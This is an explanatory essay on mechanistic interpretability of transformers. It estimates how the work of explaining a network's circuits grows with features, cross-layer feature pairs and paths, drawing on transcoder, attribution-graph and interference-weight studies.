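# Does the effort of explaining a neural network grow with its features or with the interactions between them?

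## What does it mean to explain a circuit, and what is the effort spent on?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain, in terms a person can follow, how a trained neural network produces its outputs. It is often compared to recovering a program's source code from the compiled version. In circuit analysis, one of its main methods, the analyst identifies features, which are the properties of a text that the network represents, and traces how they affect one another from layer to layer up to the output. The resulting explanation describes both the features and the interactions between them, and larger networks have more of both. Researchers have produced such explanations mostly for narrow tasks and short prompts. Estimating the effort needed for a much larger model requires knowing whether that effort grows mainly with the number of features or with the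 interactions between them.

### Inside a transformer

Almost all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and the model then converts the last vector into a score, or logit, for every token that could come next. Each layer contains several attention heads and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. The attention heads work in parallel, moving information between token positions. The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix of weights, applies a simple nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers (the neurons), and multiplies the results by a second matrix.

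Circuit analysis depends a lot on how the layers connect. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the running vector at each position as a residual stream. Each layer reads from this vector, computes something, and adds the result back in. The stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the original token vector and everything the earlier layers have added. Whatever a layer writes stays there unless a later layer removes it, so layer 12 can read what layer 2 wrote with no help from the layers in between. Since reading and writing are both linear, multiplying the earlier layer's output weights by the later layer's input weights gives "virtual weights" that link the two directly. Every layer has such a link to every later layer, so a new layer at the top adds a set of possible connections for each layer below it.

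### Features and dictionaries

A feature is a direction or learned unit inside the network that responds to a recognisable property of the input, such as the word "digital", or promotes a recognisable output, such as a word that starts with D. Neurons that each stand for a single feature seem to be rare in language models.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) offered an explanation and tested it on very small networks with synthetic data. One of these networks had to store five features in two dimensions. When all the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When the features were sparse, meaning usually zero, it stored extra ones by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition. The overlap causes interference, in which one active feature looks like a faint activation of its neighbours.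 This does little harm as long as few features are active together. The researchers said it was very unclear how far the toy results carry over to real networks.

Researchers try to undo superposition with a sparse dictionary. They train a second, much wider network to reproduce some of the first network's internal activity with only a few units active at once. Many of these units have a meaning that people can recognise. A transcoder is a sparse dictionary that replaces an MLP and learns to produce the MLP's output from its input. That makes the direct effect of one feature on another easy to calculate, because the nonlinear step is now inside the features. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

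Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained CLTs on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from their employer, Anthropic. Their largest dictionary for the research model had 10 million features, of which an average of 88 were active at any one token. The largest for Haiku had 30 million, with an average of 235 active. Replacing the research model's MLPs with the features changed its top prediction on 50% of a set of prompts, from which the researchers had removed the very easy cases.

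### An acronym, traced twice

Ameisen and colleagues gave the 18-layer model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and it continued with "DAG". To explain this, they drew an attribution graph. Its nodes are the features active at each position, the prompt's tokens, the candidate outputs, and error terms for what the dictionary did not capture. An edge is the direct linear effect of one node on a later one, and a path is a chain of edges. A circuit is the set of nodes and edges that carries out the behaviour.

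In simplified form, the DAG circuit has three paths, which start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Features for each word promote features for saying that word's first letter in the right place. The ones for D and A feed a group of features for "DA" followed by something, and a later group for "DAG" as a whole promotes the output. Each group also has a direct edge to the output. Three features respond to the word "digital" in different spellings and contexts, but for this prompt all that matters is that the word starts with D, so the researchers merged them into one supernode, a group of nodes that they treat as a unit. "National" has almost no influence in the graph. The researchers suspect that it acts by changing the attention patterns, which their method holds fixed and cannot explain.

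*How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024) had already traced much the same skill in GPT-2 small, the smallest of the GPT-2 models that OpenAI published in 2019. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads followed by an MLP. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, lists its residual stream as 768 numbers wide, its vocabulary as 50,257 tokens and its size as 124 million parameters. Many papers, including the acronym paper, give 117 million, repeating a counting error that OpenAI later acknowledged.

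The acronym circuit in GPT-2 small consists of 8 of the model's 144 heads, and the MLPs turned out not to matter. The researchers found the heads by activation patching, which means replacing one component's activity with its activity on an altered prompt and measuring how much the prediction suffers. When they replaced the output of every other head with its average, the model did the task slightly better than it did with all its heads intact.

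GPT-2 small became a standard test case for practical reasons. Its weights are public, and García-Carrasco and colleagues needed only one 40-gigabyte graphics processor for their experiments. They describe the field as developing its methods on small models before moving to larger ones. Researchers have also explained an unusual number of circuits in GPT-2 small. Their paper lists a circuit of 26 attention heads, in seven classes, that identifies the indirect object of a sentence, and another that handles "greater than" comparisons. These completed explanations make the model a natural starting point for a forecast.

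However, the number of parts in a circuit depends on the analyst's choice of unit, even before model size is considered. For another acronym prompt, "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", Ameisen and colleagues' graph has 55 nodes at their default level of pruning (the removal of nodes and edges with little influence) and 236 at a gentler one. Most of those nodes are MLP features, which the GPT-2 small analysis set aside. Dividing these counts by that analysis's 8 heads would not give a meaningful ratio, because the models differ and the 8 heads cover a whole family of prompts, while the graph covers one.

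### Computing, understanding, checking

"Effort" can mean at least three different costs, which need not grow together.

Computing the graph takes machine time, most of it spent at the start on training the dictionary. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that it takes roughly 210 hours on an H100 processor to train a CLT with 2 million features for the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2, and 3,844 hours to train one with 5 million features for the 9-billion version. Every later graph can reuse the same dictionary. Anthropic (2025) has also released a library that generates attribution graphs for popular open-weight models, so outside researchers no longer have to build the tools from scratch.

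Understanding the graph takes attention, so far mostly from humans. Somebody has to look at the texts on which a feature is active, label it, merge it with similar features, follow its edges and settle on an account of what is going on. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) put this at a few hours per circuit for prompts of only tens of words. Labelling features and tracing their connections also overlap. For the abstract features in the middle layers, Ameisen and colleagues sometimes consulted a feature's neighbours to name it. In their study of addition, they at first took one feature to stand for sums that end in 5, when it detected one number ending in 6 and another ending in 9. Both readings fit the example texts, but the feature's place in the computation distinguishes them.

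The graph describes the substitute network, which may get the same answer by different means, so it has to be checked by intervening on the original model. In the DAG case, the researchers flipped the sign of a supernode's activity and watched what changed downstream. Suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the "DA" features, as the graph predicted. Suppressing the lone feature for A in second place barely changed the output until they suppressed it five times as strongly. With attention patterns fixed, the direct effect of one feature on the next is almost bound to appear, because the graph's edge and the experiment both depend on the same fixed weights. The informative result is whether the effect continues to the feature after that and then to the output, so checking is largely about testing chains of features, even when each edge is easy to read.

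Explanation effort means the work of understanding and checking, whether people or AI systems do it. Cheaper processors reduce the cost of computing a graph but don't make it easier to read.

### One prompt or every prompt

An attribution graph explains one output on one prompt. A global description would hold for every input. Ameisen and colleagues call a global description with interpretable units and edges the "North Star" of circuit research, and they say their own graphs fall short of it.

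Explaining a model's behavior on a single prompt is a much smaller task than describing the model globally. On a single prompt, nearly all of the dictionary's millions of features are inactive, and the analyst can usually ignore them, though sometimes it matters that one feature kept another from becoming active. A global description has to account for all the features, as well as the virtual weights between features that never occur together. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a 2026 note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits series, writing out every connection in a one-layer transformer turned 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights.

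Many of those are interference weights, which are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour and exist because features share a limited space. For instance, the largest direct weight from the token "IN" to any output promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so an analyst who started with the largest weights would start by explaining interference. The number of connections is therefore a poor guide to how many need explaining.

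### What might set the effort

One view is that explanation effort grows in proportion to the number of features. Each feature needs a label and a short description of what it does, and covering its few important neighbours adds a roughly fixed amount of work. A dictionary with ten times as many features would therefore take ten times as much work to explain.

A competing view holds that labeling features takes little effort and that the hard part is explaining how they act on one another. On this view, the quantity to track is the number of interacting feature pairs across layers.

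The difficulty may instead depend on how many steps a computation takes, or on how many separate routes lead from input to output. Ameisen and colleagues, for example, use average path length to measure a graph's complexity, reasoning that a shorter path has fewer links to interpret.

Whether the effort of explaining a network grows with its features or with pairs of features depends on the connections per feature, the average number of other features whose link to a given feature an explanation must describe. Each link joins two features, so the number of links is the number of features times the connections per feature, divided by two. A model with 10,000 features and 20 connections each has 100,000 links. If the model grows to a million features and each still has 20 connections that matter, there are 10 million links. Features and links have both increased a hundredfold, so counting either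 gives the same forecast of effort. If connections per feature also rise a hundredfold, to 2,000, there are a billion links. The work has then grown by a factor of 10,000, while a forecast from the feature count would predict only a factor of 100.

The number of connections per feature can differ between an explanation of one prompt and an explanation of all prompts. In Haiku, features that promote numbers ending in 5 receive input from features for 6 + 9, for 7 + 8, and so on. Of these links, an explanation of the answer to 36 + 59 needs only the one from 6 + 9, while a global account needs the others as well. Connections per feature could therefore stay flat in single-prompt graphs while rising in the global description, so evidence about one does not settle the other.

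It also doesn't settle the claim about chains. Even if the number of onward connections stays at twenty per step, there are 8,000 possible routes over three steps, and each further step multiplies that number by twenty. Whether this makes explanation harder depends on whether a person has to follow each route separately or can understand a link once and reuse that understanding wherever the link appears.

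## How many interactions and paths could a deep model contain?

To calculate the upper limits, suppose a network has L layers with n features in each, for a total of N = nL features. A feature can act on any feature in a later layer, because the residual stream carries its output forward. It cannot act on features in its own layer, because they all read the stream before any of them writes to it.

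Suppose a model has L layers with n features each. If features interacted only between neighbouring layers, each of the L − 1 boundaries would have n² pairs of features, for a total of n²(L − 1). In a transformer, though, any two layers can interact. There are L(L − 1)/2 ways to choose two layers, and each choice allows n² pairs, so there are n²L(L − 1)/2 cross-layer pairs.

A path runs from the input to the output and passes through at most one feature per layer. At each layer it has n + 1 options, because it can go through one of the n features or bypass the layer in the residual stream. Over L layers that makes (n + 1)^L paths. One of them bypasses every layer, and N of them touch a single feature. Each cross-layer pair of features adds one path that touches only those two, and the remaining paths touch three or more.

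### Twelve features, arranged five ways

A network with only 12 features shows how differently the counts behave when the same features form more and more layers.

| Layers (L) | Features per layer (n) | Adjacent-layer pairs | All cross-layer pairs | Paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 36 | 36 | 49 |
| 3 | 4 | 32 | 48 | 125 |
| 4 | 3 | 27 | 54 | 256 |
| 6 | 2 | 20 | 60 | 729 |
| 12 | 1 | 11 | 66 | 4,096 |

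Going from two layers to twelve raises the number of cross-layer pairs from 36 to 66, which is less than double, while the number of paths grows about 84-fold. The pair count levels off because 12 features form only 66 pairs in total, and with one feature per layer, all of them are cross-layer. The pair count equals N²(1 − 1/L)/2, so for any fixed number of features, adding layers can at most double the count of a two-layer network. Adjacent-layer pairs become rarer with depth, so an analyst who counted only those would conclude that the deepest network had the fewest interactions.

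The number of cross-layer interactions and compositional depth are therefore different variables. A two-layer network with 500 features in each layer has 250,000 cross-layer pairs, but none of its computations can take more than two steps from feature to output. The 12-layer network in the table has only 66 pairs but can contain a chain of 12 features. Real models usually get wider and deeper together, so both variables increase, which makes it easy to attribute a difficulty caused by long chains to the number of interactions, or vice versa.

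Ameisen and colleagues trained a dictionary of 10 million features for their research model. The features occupy 17 of the model's 18 layers, because the first has no MLP. If they divide evenly, each layer has about 588,000 of them. The whole dictionary then has about 4.7 × 10¹³ (47 trillion) cross-layer pairs and about 10⁹⁸ paths.

The same researchers also trained a dictionary of 300,000 features. It has about 42 billion pairs, some 1,100 times fewer, even though the network is the same. Each pair also combines multiple paths, because the weight between two features is the sum of all the linear routes that connect them, both directly through the residual stream and through attention heads.

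### Where the quadratic growth comes from

In the evenly divided network, each feature can pair with any of the n(L − 1) features outside its own layer. Multiplying this by N and halving gives the pair count again. (Counting each link only at the feature where it starts gives a total of N times the average number of outgoing links.) Each feature has about 9.4 million possible partners in the 10-million-feature dictionary and about 282,000 in the smaller one. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features because each added feature can pair with nearly all the others.

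An explanation only has to cover the links that matter. If the number of important links per feature grows in proportion to N^a, where N is the number of features, the total number of important links grows in proportion to N^(1 + a). When a is 0, important links grow as fast as features, and when a is 1, they grow as fast as the possible pairs. Values in between are also possible, and at a = 1/2, a hundredfold increase in features brings a thousandfold increase in important links. The value of a depends on how many of the possible pairs a trained model uses, so counting the possible pairs can't determine it.

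### Multiplying out a transformer

Elhage and colleagues showed how to write the output of a transformer with attention heads but no MLPs as a sum with one term per path. They call this method path expansion.

The model's computation is a product. It starts with the embedding, which turns tokens into vectors, has one factor for each layer, and ends with the unembedding, which turns the final vectors into logits. Each layer's factor is the sum of the identity, which represents the residual stream passing through unchanged, and one term for each attention head. With two layers of H heads, expanding the product gives 1 + 2H + H² = (1 + H)² terms.

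The single term is the direct path from embedding to unembedding. It can only reflect which token tends to follow the current one, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Each of the 2H terms passes through one head, and each of the H² terms passes through one head in each layer. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair of heads a virtual attention head, because moving information twice amounts to one longer move. For example, a head that finds the subject of a clause and a head that finds the previous clause could together fetch the subject of the previous clause.

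Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) had already derived the same structure in *Attention is not all you need*. In a model with L layers of H heads each, the number of paths through exactly l heads is the number of ways to choose l layers, times H^l. GPT-2 small, with 12 layers of 12 heads, has 144 paths through one head, 9,504 through two and 380,160 through three. The total over all lengths is 13¹², about 23 trillion. For any given length, the count grows only as a power of the number of layers, linearly for single heads, quadratically for pairs and cubically for triples. The total grows exponentially because a deeper network also allows longer paths.

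The expansion is exact only if one freezes the attention patterns (how strongly each head draws on each position). MLPs break it because their nonlinearity prevents multiplying the layers out. Transcoder features partly restore it because the links between them are linear until each feature's activation threshold is applied. A path through features is therefore a possible route of influence, and it carries influence on a given prompt only if every feature along it is active.

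### Three ways for heads to combine

An attention head compares a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each position it can draw on. How closely they match determines how much the head takes from that position, and a value vector determines what it takes. A later head can therefore use an earlier head's output to form its queries, keys or values, which Elhage and colleagues call Q-, K- and V-composition.

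V-composition changes what information the later head moves, and it produces the virtual heads in the expansion above. Q- and K-composition change where the later head moves information from, so they can't be described as virtual heads and require a separate expansion of the attention scores. In a two-layer model, the query and the key can each come directly from the token or through any of the H first-layer heads, which gives (1 + H)² terms for each second-layer head. With 12 heads per layer, the expansion has 169 terms for each second-layer head's attention scores.

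Induction heads, which continue repeated text, depend on K-composition. Given "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", the model should continue with "ley". A head in the first layer marks each position with the token just before it. The induction head builds its keys from those marks, so a query for "Durs" matches the position right after the first "Durs", and the head copies the "ley" there. In the expansion of the logits, this is a path through just one head, although the computation takes two steps, so path length can understate compositional depth.

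The same gap limits the conclusions we can draw from an experiment by Dong and colleagues. They trained three small six-layer networks to memorise labels, sort letters and find the outermost points in a set, then tested random samples of paths of each length on their own. Paths through a single head reached accuracies above 0.8, 0.6 and 0.65 on the three tasks, while longer paths did little better than guessing. They concluded that transformers rely almost exclusively on short paths. If that were also true of large language models, most of their trillions of paths would be irrelevant. But the attention patterns on a short path still depend on earlier layers, so the result is weak evidence that the computation itself is short.

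### The edges of GPT-2 small

Most published edge counts treat whole attention heads and MLPs as nodes, and a model has far fewer of these than features. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, count 32,000 edges of this kind in GPT-2 small. Their count includes edges between distant layers and separate edges into each head's query, key and value.

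The figure follows from the model's shape. Twelve layers form 66 pairs. In each pair, the 13 components of the earlier layer (12 heads and an MLP) can feed the 36 head inputs of the later one, which makes 30,888 edges. Edges into the MLPs, including those from heads in the same layer, add 1,002, and edges into the final output add 156. The total is 32,046, excluding edges that start at the token embedding.

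Other definitions give very different totals for the same model:

- *Circuit Condensation* (2026) uses a head-level graph with only 2,041 edges.
- *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) gives every component a separate node at each token position, and arrives at an average of about 593,000 edges on one set of indirect-object prompts. This number rises with the length of the prompt.
- Taking individual MLP neurons as nodes, with 3,072 in each layer, the pair formula gives about 623 million cross-layer pairs, before counting any attention heads.

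Edge counts can therefore be compared only if they use the same definition of an edge. On the same indirect-object prompts, Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, has about 25.7 million position-specific edges, 43 times as many as GPT-2 small. All of these are counts of candidate edges. In the head-level graphs of *Circuit Condensation*, Qwen3-4B has 22 times as many edges as GPT-2 small, but the two models' circuits were similar in size after training to concentrate them.

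### Quadratic edges, exponential paths

The number of edges in a model grows with the square of the number of nodes, because each node can connect to every later node. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) gives this relation in its formal section, but its introduction mistakenly states that models contain "exponentially more edges than nodes". If edges grew as 2^N, the 156 heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small would have around 10⁴⁷ edges instead of about 32,000. The paper's argument still mostly holds, because even quadratic growth makes a search over edges between individual neurons require a lot of computation, which is why the researchers remove nodes instead.

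Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, count 3,872,820 edges in CodeLlama-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model for writing code. The model has 40 layers of 40 heads, and the calculation used above for GPT-2 small gives the same number of edges. CodeLlama-13B has 1,640 heads and MLPs, 10.5 times as many as GPT-2 small, and 121 times as many edges, which is close to the square of 10.5 (110). It has 41⁴⁰, or about 3 × 10⁶⁴, paths through attention heads, compared with 23 trillion in GPT-2 small.

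The number of paths grows exponentially with depth. Doubling the number of layers at a fixed width squares the number of paths. Widening a network of fixed depth has a milder but still large effect. In a network with L layers, having ten times as many features per layer multiplies the number of paths by roughly 10^L.

Paths share links, so an exponential number of paths does not necessarily mean an exponential amount of work. In the 12-layer example, all 4,096 paths are made from 91 links: 66 between features, 12 from the input, 12 to the output and one directly from input to output. The model never goes through the paths one at a time, since each layer adds its output to a running total that already combines everything before it. Elhage and colleagues point out that computing every path separately would be extremely slow, and exponentially slower in deeper models.

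## How many of the possible interactions does a model use?

The largest dictionary for the 18-layer research model has about 47 trillion cross-layer pairs of features. Nearly all of these pairs have a nonzero weight between them because the features share one residual stream. Many of these weights never affect the model's output. Estimating how many do requires calculating the weights and then separating the useful ones from those that are side effects of packing many features into the same residual stream.

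### Virtual weights

Ameisen and colleagues distinguish three ways for one feature to influence a later one. The later feature can read the earlier one's output directly from the residual stream, attention heads can carry that output to another token position, or features in between can pass the influence on. Only the direct route has the same strength on every prompt, and that strength is the virtual weight.

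The calculation uses two kinds of vector from the transcoder. A feature's encoder vector is the direction in the residual stream that activates the feature. Its decoder vectors are what the feature adds to the stream when it is active, and in a CLT it has one for each layer it writes to. For a feature s in layer ℓₛ and a feature t in a later layer ℓₜ, the virtual weight is

V(s, t) = [d(s, ℓₛ) + d(s, ℓₛ + 1) + … + d(s, ℓₜ − 1)] · e(t)

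Here d(s, ℓ) is the vector that s writes at layer ℓ, and e(t) is the encoder vector of t. The dot product measures how strongly everything s has written so far points in the direction that activates t. Multiplying V by the activation of s gives the direct effect of s on t for a particular prompt. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) had already split the effect this way, into input-dependent and input-independent parts.

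The virtual weight between two features is zero only if their directions are exactly perpendicular. A residual stream with 768 dimensions can hold only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, far fewer than the features in a typical dictionary. Most pairs therefore have a nonzero weight, even when the model doesn't use the connection.

Some of the useless weights are large. In the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest virtual weights of a feature that promotes the names of games. A few made sense, such as a link to a feature for Ultimate frisbee, but many others had no clear relation to games.

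### Interference in a network with a known answer

It's hard to prove that a strange-looking weight is useless, because it might do something the analyst hasn't thought of. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) avoided this problem in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* by training small networks on tasks where they knew which connections should exist. They describe the note as very preliminary and ask readers to treat it like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting.

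One of their networks has to copy 100 features through a space of 20 dimensions. Each output should depend only on its own input, so of the 10,000 weights between inputs and outputs, 100 should be positive and the other 9,900 should be zero. The network can't achieve this because the 100 directions have to overlap. If they all have the same length, the typical (root-mean-square) overlap between two of them is at least 0.2, compared with 1 for a direction with itself. When the researchers trained a second copy from a different random start, the 100 useful weights were clearly positive in both copies. The other weights were unrelated between the copies, as one would expect of noise.

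In this network the useful weights are also the largest, so an analyst could find them by ignoring the small ones. That doesn't work in a second toy model, which represents 128 features in 16 dimensions and has to compute a sparse random set of connections between them. About 200 of its 16,384 weights should be nonzero, but the useful weights and the interference weights overlap in size. This is closer to what Anthropic's researchers had seen in a real one-layer language model.

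A third experiment has two groups of 100 features, and features from different groups are never active together. The weights between the groups vary more than the weights within them, and some are very large and negative. One would expect this if training penalises an overlap only when both features are active. Some of the largest weights can therefore connect unrelated features.

Olah and colleagues define interference in two ways:

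- **By comparison with ideal weights.** Imagine expanding the network so that every pair of features has its own independent weight, and then training those weights directly. Interference is the difference between the observed weights and these ideal ones, so a single weight can be partly useful and partly interference.
- **By effect on the loss.** The loss measures how badly the model predicts. Remove one weight and see what happens. If the loss rises, the weight is useful, and if it falls or stays the same, the weight is interference.

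Neither definition is practical for a large dictionary. Comparing with ideal weights means storing a weight for every pair and training all of them on a lot of data. Storing weights for the 47 trillion pairs would take about 94 terabytes at two bytes per weight. Measuring the effect on the loss avoids the storage but requires a separate test for each pair. Olah and colleagues worry that dictionaries will eventually need billions of features, and a dictionary of one billion would have 10,000 times as many pairs as one of 10 million.

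Which weights an explanation can leave out also depends on its purpose. Interference weights do connect features, and according to one hypothesis they help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. Olah and colleagues think analysts can probably ignore interference when studying a model's alignment, but they aren't fully convinced. An analyst who wanted to predict every way of fooling a model would have to consider many more connections.

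### Filtering by co-activation

A cheaper approach is to check which features are ever active together. A virtual weight does nothing while its source is inactive, and a positive weight does nothing if its target stays inactive too. Ameisen and colleagues multiply each virtual weight by a statistic about how the two features behave on real text. The expected residual attribution, or ERA, is

ERA(s, t) = V(s, t) × average of (activation of s, counted only where t is active)

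A pair with a weight of 5 that is never active together scores 0. A pair with a weight of 0.5 that is active together on 1% of tokens, with s at an activation of 2 each time, scores 0.01 and ranks higher. Weak activations often have little to do with a feature's main meaning, so the researchers also use a target-weighted version, TWERA, which gives more weight to tokens where t is strongly active:

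TWERA(s, t) = V(s, t) × average of (activation of s × activation of t) ÷ average activation of t

Ranking the game feature's links by TWERA kept the one to Ultimate frisbee near the top and removed many unrelated connections.

The researchers then took a larger sample of 1,000 features that appear in their graphs for addition problems, spread evenly over the layers, and checked all of their connections against about 150 million tokens of text. Most of the weights were small, and in many of the smallest size ranges, fewer than 10% of the weights connected features that were ever active together. Even among the largest positive weights, beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion went unused.

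The researchers call this suggestive rather than conclusive, since the sample could have missed the tokens where a connection matters. For a whole dictionary, the sample would miss most pairs of features. The largest dictionary averages 88 active features per token, or about 3,800 pairs. Even if every token had a new set of pairs, 150 million tokens would cover only around 1% of the 47 trillion possible pairs. So if two rare features never appear together, that is weak evidence that the connection between them is useless.

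A more basic problem with co-activation is that it can miss inhibition, where one feature keeps another from becoming active. If a negative weight does this perfectly, the two features are never active together, so ERA and TWERA are both zero and the filter discards a working connection. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, features for known people and things suppress features for being unable to answer. An explanation of why the model answers a question, or why it makes up an answer, needs to include those links.

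TWERA can also give a high score to a pair of features with a tiny virtual weight if the two are often active together. The ranking then depends mostly on the text and little on the weights. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) object to this in *Circuit Insights* because a different set of texts could produce a different list of important connections.

Golimblevskaia and colleagues' alternative, WeightLens, relies on the weights. It keeps a connection between two features only if its weight is an outlier, at least three standard deviations from the average, and uses these connections to guess which tokens activate a feature. It then runs the model to check the guesses. This check works for features that respond to particular tokens, but not for those that depend on context. WeightLens also has no way to validate the tokens that a feature seems to promote in the output, so some of those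 tokens may be the result of interference.

### A global circuit for arithmetic

Another way to avoid interference is to study only the features that matter for one narrow task. Ameisen and colleagues gave their models all 10,000 problems that add two numbers from 0 to 99, and kept the features active on at least 10 of them. In the 18-layer model, 2,931 features were prominent on these problems. If they are spread evenly over the layers, they form about 4 million cross-layer pairs. The largest dictionary has about 12 million times as many.

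Most of the remaining connections were interpretable and formed a general version of the circuit for 36 + 59. Some features detect one of the two numbers, exactly or approximately. They feed "lookup table" features, which detect combinations such as one number ending in 6 and the other ending in 9. These feed features for properties of the sum, such as ending in 5 or being close to 92, which combine to give the answer.

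The lookup step is necessary, along with its additional set of connections, because no feature can detect "the sum is 5" directly from the separate numbers. A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total passes a threshold. Its totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 therefore have the same sum as its totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, since both pairs use the same four numbers. A feature that is active on both of the first two problems must also be active on at least one of the other two, neither of which equals 5.

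The task also limits how many connections each feature needs. Only five pairs of final digits have a sum that ends in 5 (0 and 5, 1 and 4, 2 and 3, 6 and 9, 7 and 8). A feature for such sums needs input from those five pairs, however many other features the model has. If most features were like this, connections per feature would stay roughly flat as models grew, although a larger dictionary might split each pair into several features.

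Addition is an unusually favourable case because the researchers could plot a feature's activity on every possible problem, which gives a complete description of what the feature does within the task. But nobody can list all the inputs on which a feature for harmful requests should be active. Ameisen and colleagues found that the global inputs to such features include features for specific kinds of harm, but they found most global connections hard to understand. They attribute this to interference and to virtual weights leaving out everything that attention heads carry between positions.

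### Counting the useful weights in a one-layer model

None of this counts the useful connections in a whole model. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, by Turner, Wu and Batson, comes closest. They trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 2.9 million parameters on English text and code. It has a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, a context length of 1,024 tokens and a residual stream of 256 dimensions. They replaced its MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features, kept an error term for what the transcoder missed, and wrote out every virtual weight.

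The weights fall into six families. The inputs are the 4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions, and each of the four heads has its own set of weights.

| Connection | Virtual weights |
|---|---|
| Input to output, directly | 21.0 million |
| Input to output, through attention | 83.9 million |
| Input to feature, directly | 21.0 million |
| Input to feature, through attention | 83.9 million |
| Feature to output | 16.8 million |
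| Input to input, setting where each head attends | 104.9 million |

The model has 331 million virtual weights, one for each connection. Writing them out separately adds no information, because they are all products of the same small matrices.

Turner and colleagues scored the weights in two ways. A weight's effectiveness is how much it changes the model's predictions, for better or worse. For a weight w that leads directly to an output token, it is

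effectiveness = ½ × w² × average of [s² × p × (1 − p)]

where s is the activation of the source and p is the probability that the model gives the token. The formula approximates how much the distribution of predictions would change without the weight. A large weight scores low if its source is rarely active, or if p is always close to 0 when the source is active. The researchers calculated effectiveness for all 331 million weights, using about 537 million tokens of text.

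A weight's helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when one removes it, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness. This measure defines interference by its effect on the loss. Even for a model this small, measuring helpfulness takes a lot of data, because a typical weight helps on some tokens and hurts on others, and one has to find out which effect is larger. For the model as a whole, the researchers estimated helpfulness from random samples, using a billion tokens.

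The token "IN" shows how the effectiveness scores differ from the raw weights. Its largest direct weight promotes "utions", but other parts of the model suppress that continuation so strongly that the weight hardly matters. It is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN", and when it does have an effect, it makes the predictions worse. The two most effective weights promote "T" and "E", in that order. Both are plausible after "IN" in a word written in capitals, and "E" completes "ACETYLCHOLINE".

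Large weights aren't always misleading. For example, the largest weights of a feature for Chinese text usefully promote Chinese punctuation and the bytes that begin Chinese characters. Ranking weights by effectiveness also doesn't remove all the interference. For a feature that responds to word endings in French and other European languages, the more effective weights include both helpful and harmful ones.

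Effectiveness can also reveal inhibition, because the researchers calculate what a feature would have done without the weight. One feature is active on line breaks in computer code, but the direct weight from the line-break token is small, and the weights from other whitespace tokens are strongly negative. The feature gets its main signal from earlier code through attention. Other whitespace tokens bring in a similar signal, and the negative weights stop the feature from responding to them. A list of the largest positive weights would not have shown this inhibition.

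### Fifty million weights to explain

Turner and colleagues then removed weights, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text. The loss is in nats, a unit based on natural logarithms. A rise of 0.01 means the model gives the correct next token about 1% less probability on a typical prediction.

| Weights removed | Weights left | Compared with the original parameters | Rise in loss |
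|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 63 times | 0.0001 nats |
| 70% | 99 million | 34 times | 0.01 nats |
| 85% | 50 million | 17 times | 0.07 nats |

The full model's loss is 3.38 nats, which is 4.94 lower than the loss from guessing every token with equal probability (8.32). Removing 85% of the weights loses about 1.4% of that improvement. Performance falls substantially when only 1% of the weights are left, which is roughly the number of parameters in the original model.

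These results support the view that most possible interactions don't need explaining. Removing nearly half of the weights barely affects performance, and removing 85% reduces it modestly. Within each family, the most effective helpful weight is at least ten times as effective as any harmful one, so the model's strongest connections are mostly worth studying.

Fifty million connections is still a huge number for a model that can barely write. The network has 13,312 units (inputs, features and outputs), so each has an average of about 7,500 remaining weights, counting each weight at both ends. A better score probably wouldn't reduce this number much. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness, which would be about 158 million in the whole model. This figure is on the high side, because the averages cluster around zero and some must be positive by chance. But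 even after leaving out every weight whose effect might be zero, tens of percent of the weights were still helpful.

The count is much lower if the explanation only has to cover most of the benefit. The researchers added up the helpfulness of the helpful weights in the sample and estimated that 2.43% of all weights provide 90% of the total and 13.6% provide 99%. That would be about 8 million weights (1,200 per unit) for 90% and 45 million for 99%. These figures come from removing one weight at a time, and removing many together could do more damage, for example where two weights can stand in for each other.

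The comparison with the original parameters overstates the difficulty, because many virtual weights have a meaning on their own, while a parameter of the original network usually doesn't. An analyst can also describe a whole group of weights at once, for example by saying "This feature promotes the bytes that begin Chinese characters." Turner and colleagues suspect that the weights would be sparser if the network were described in better units, such as languages or parts of speech instead of individual tokens. They consider finding such units more promising than improving the scores. Another option is to train the dictionary so that each feature depends on only a few earlier ones, as in *sparsely connected cross layer transcoders*.

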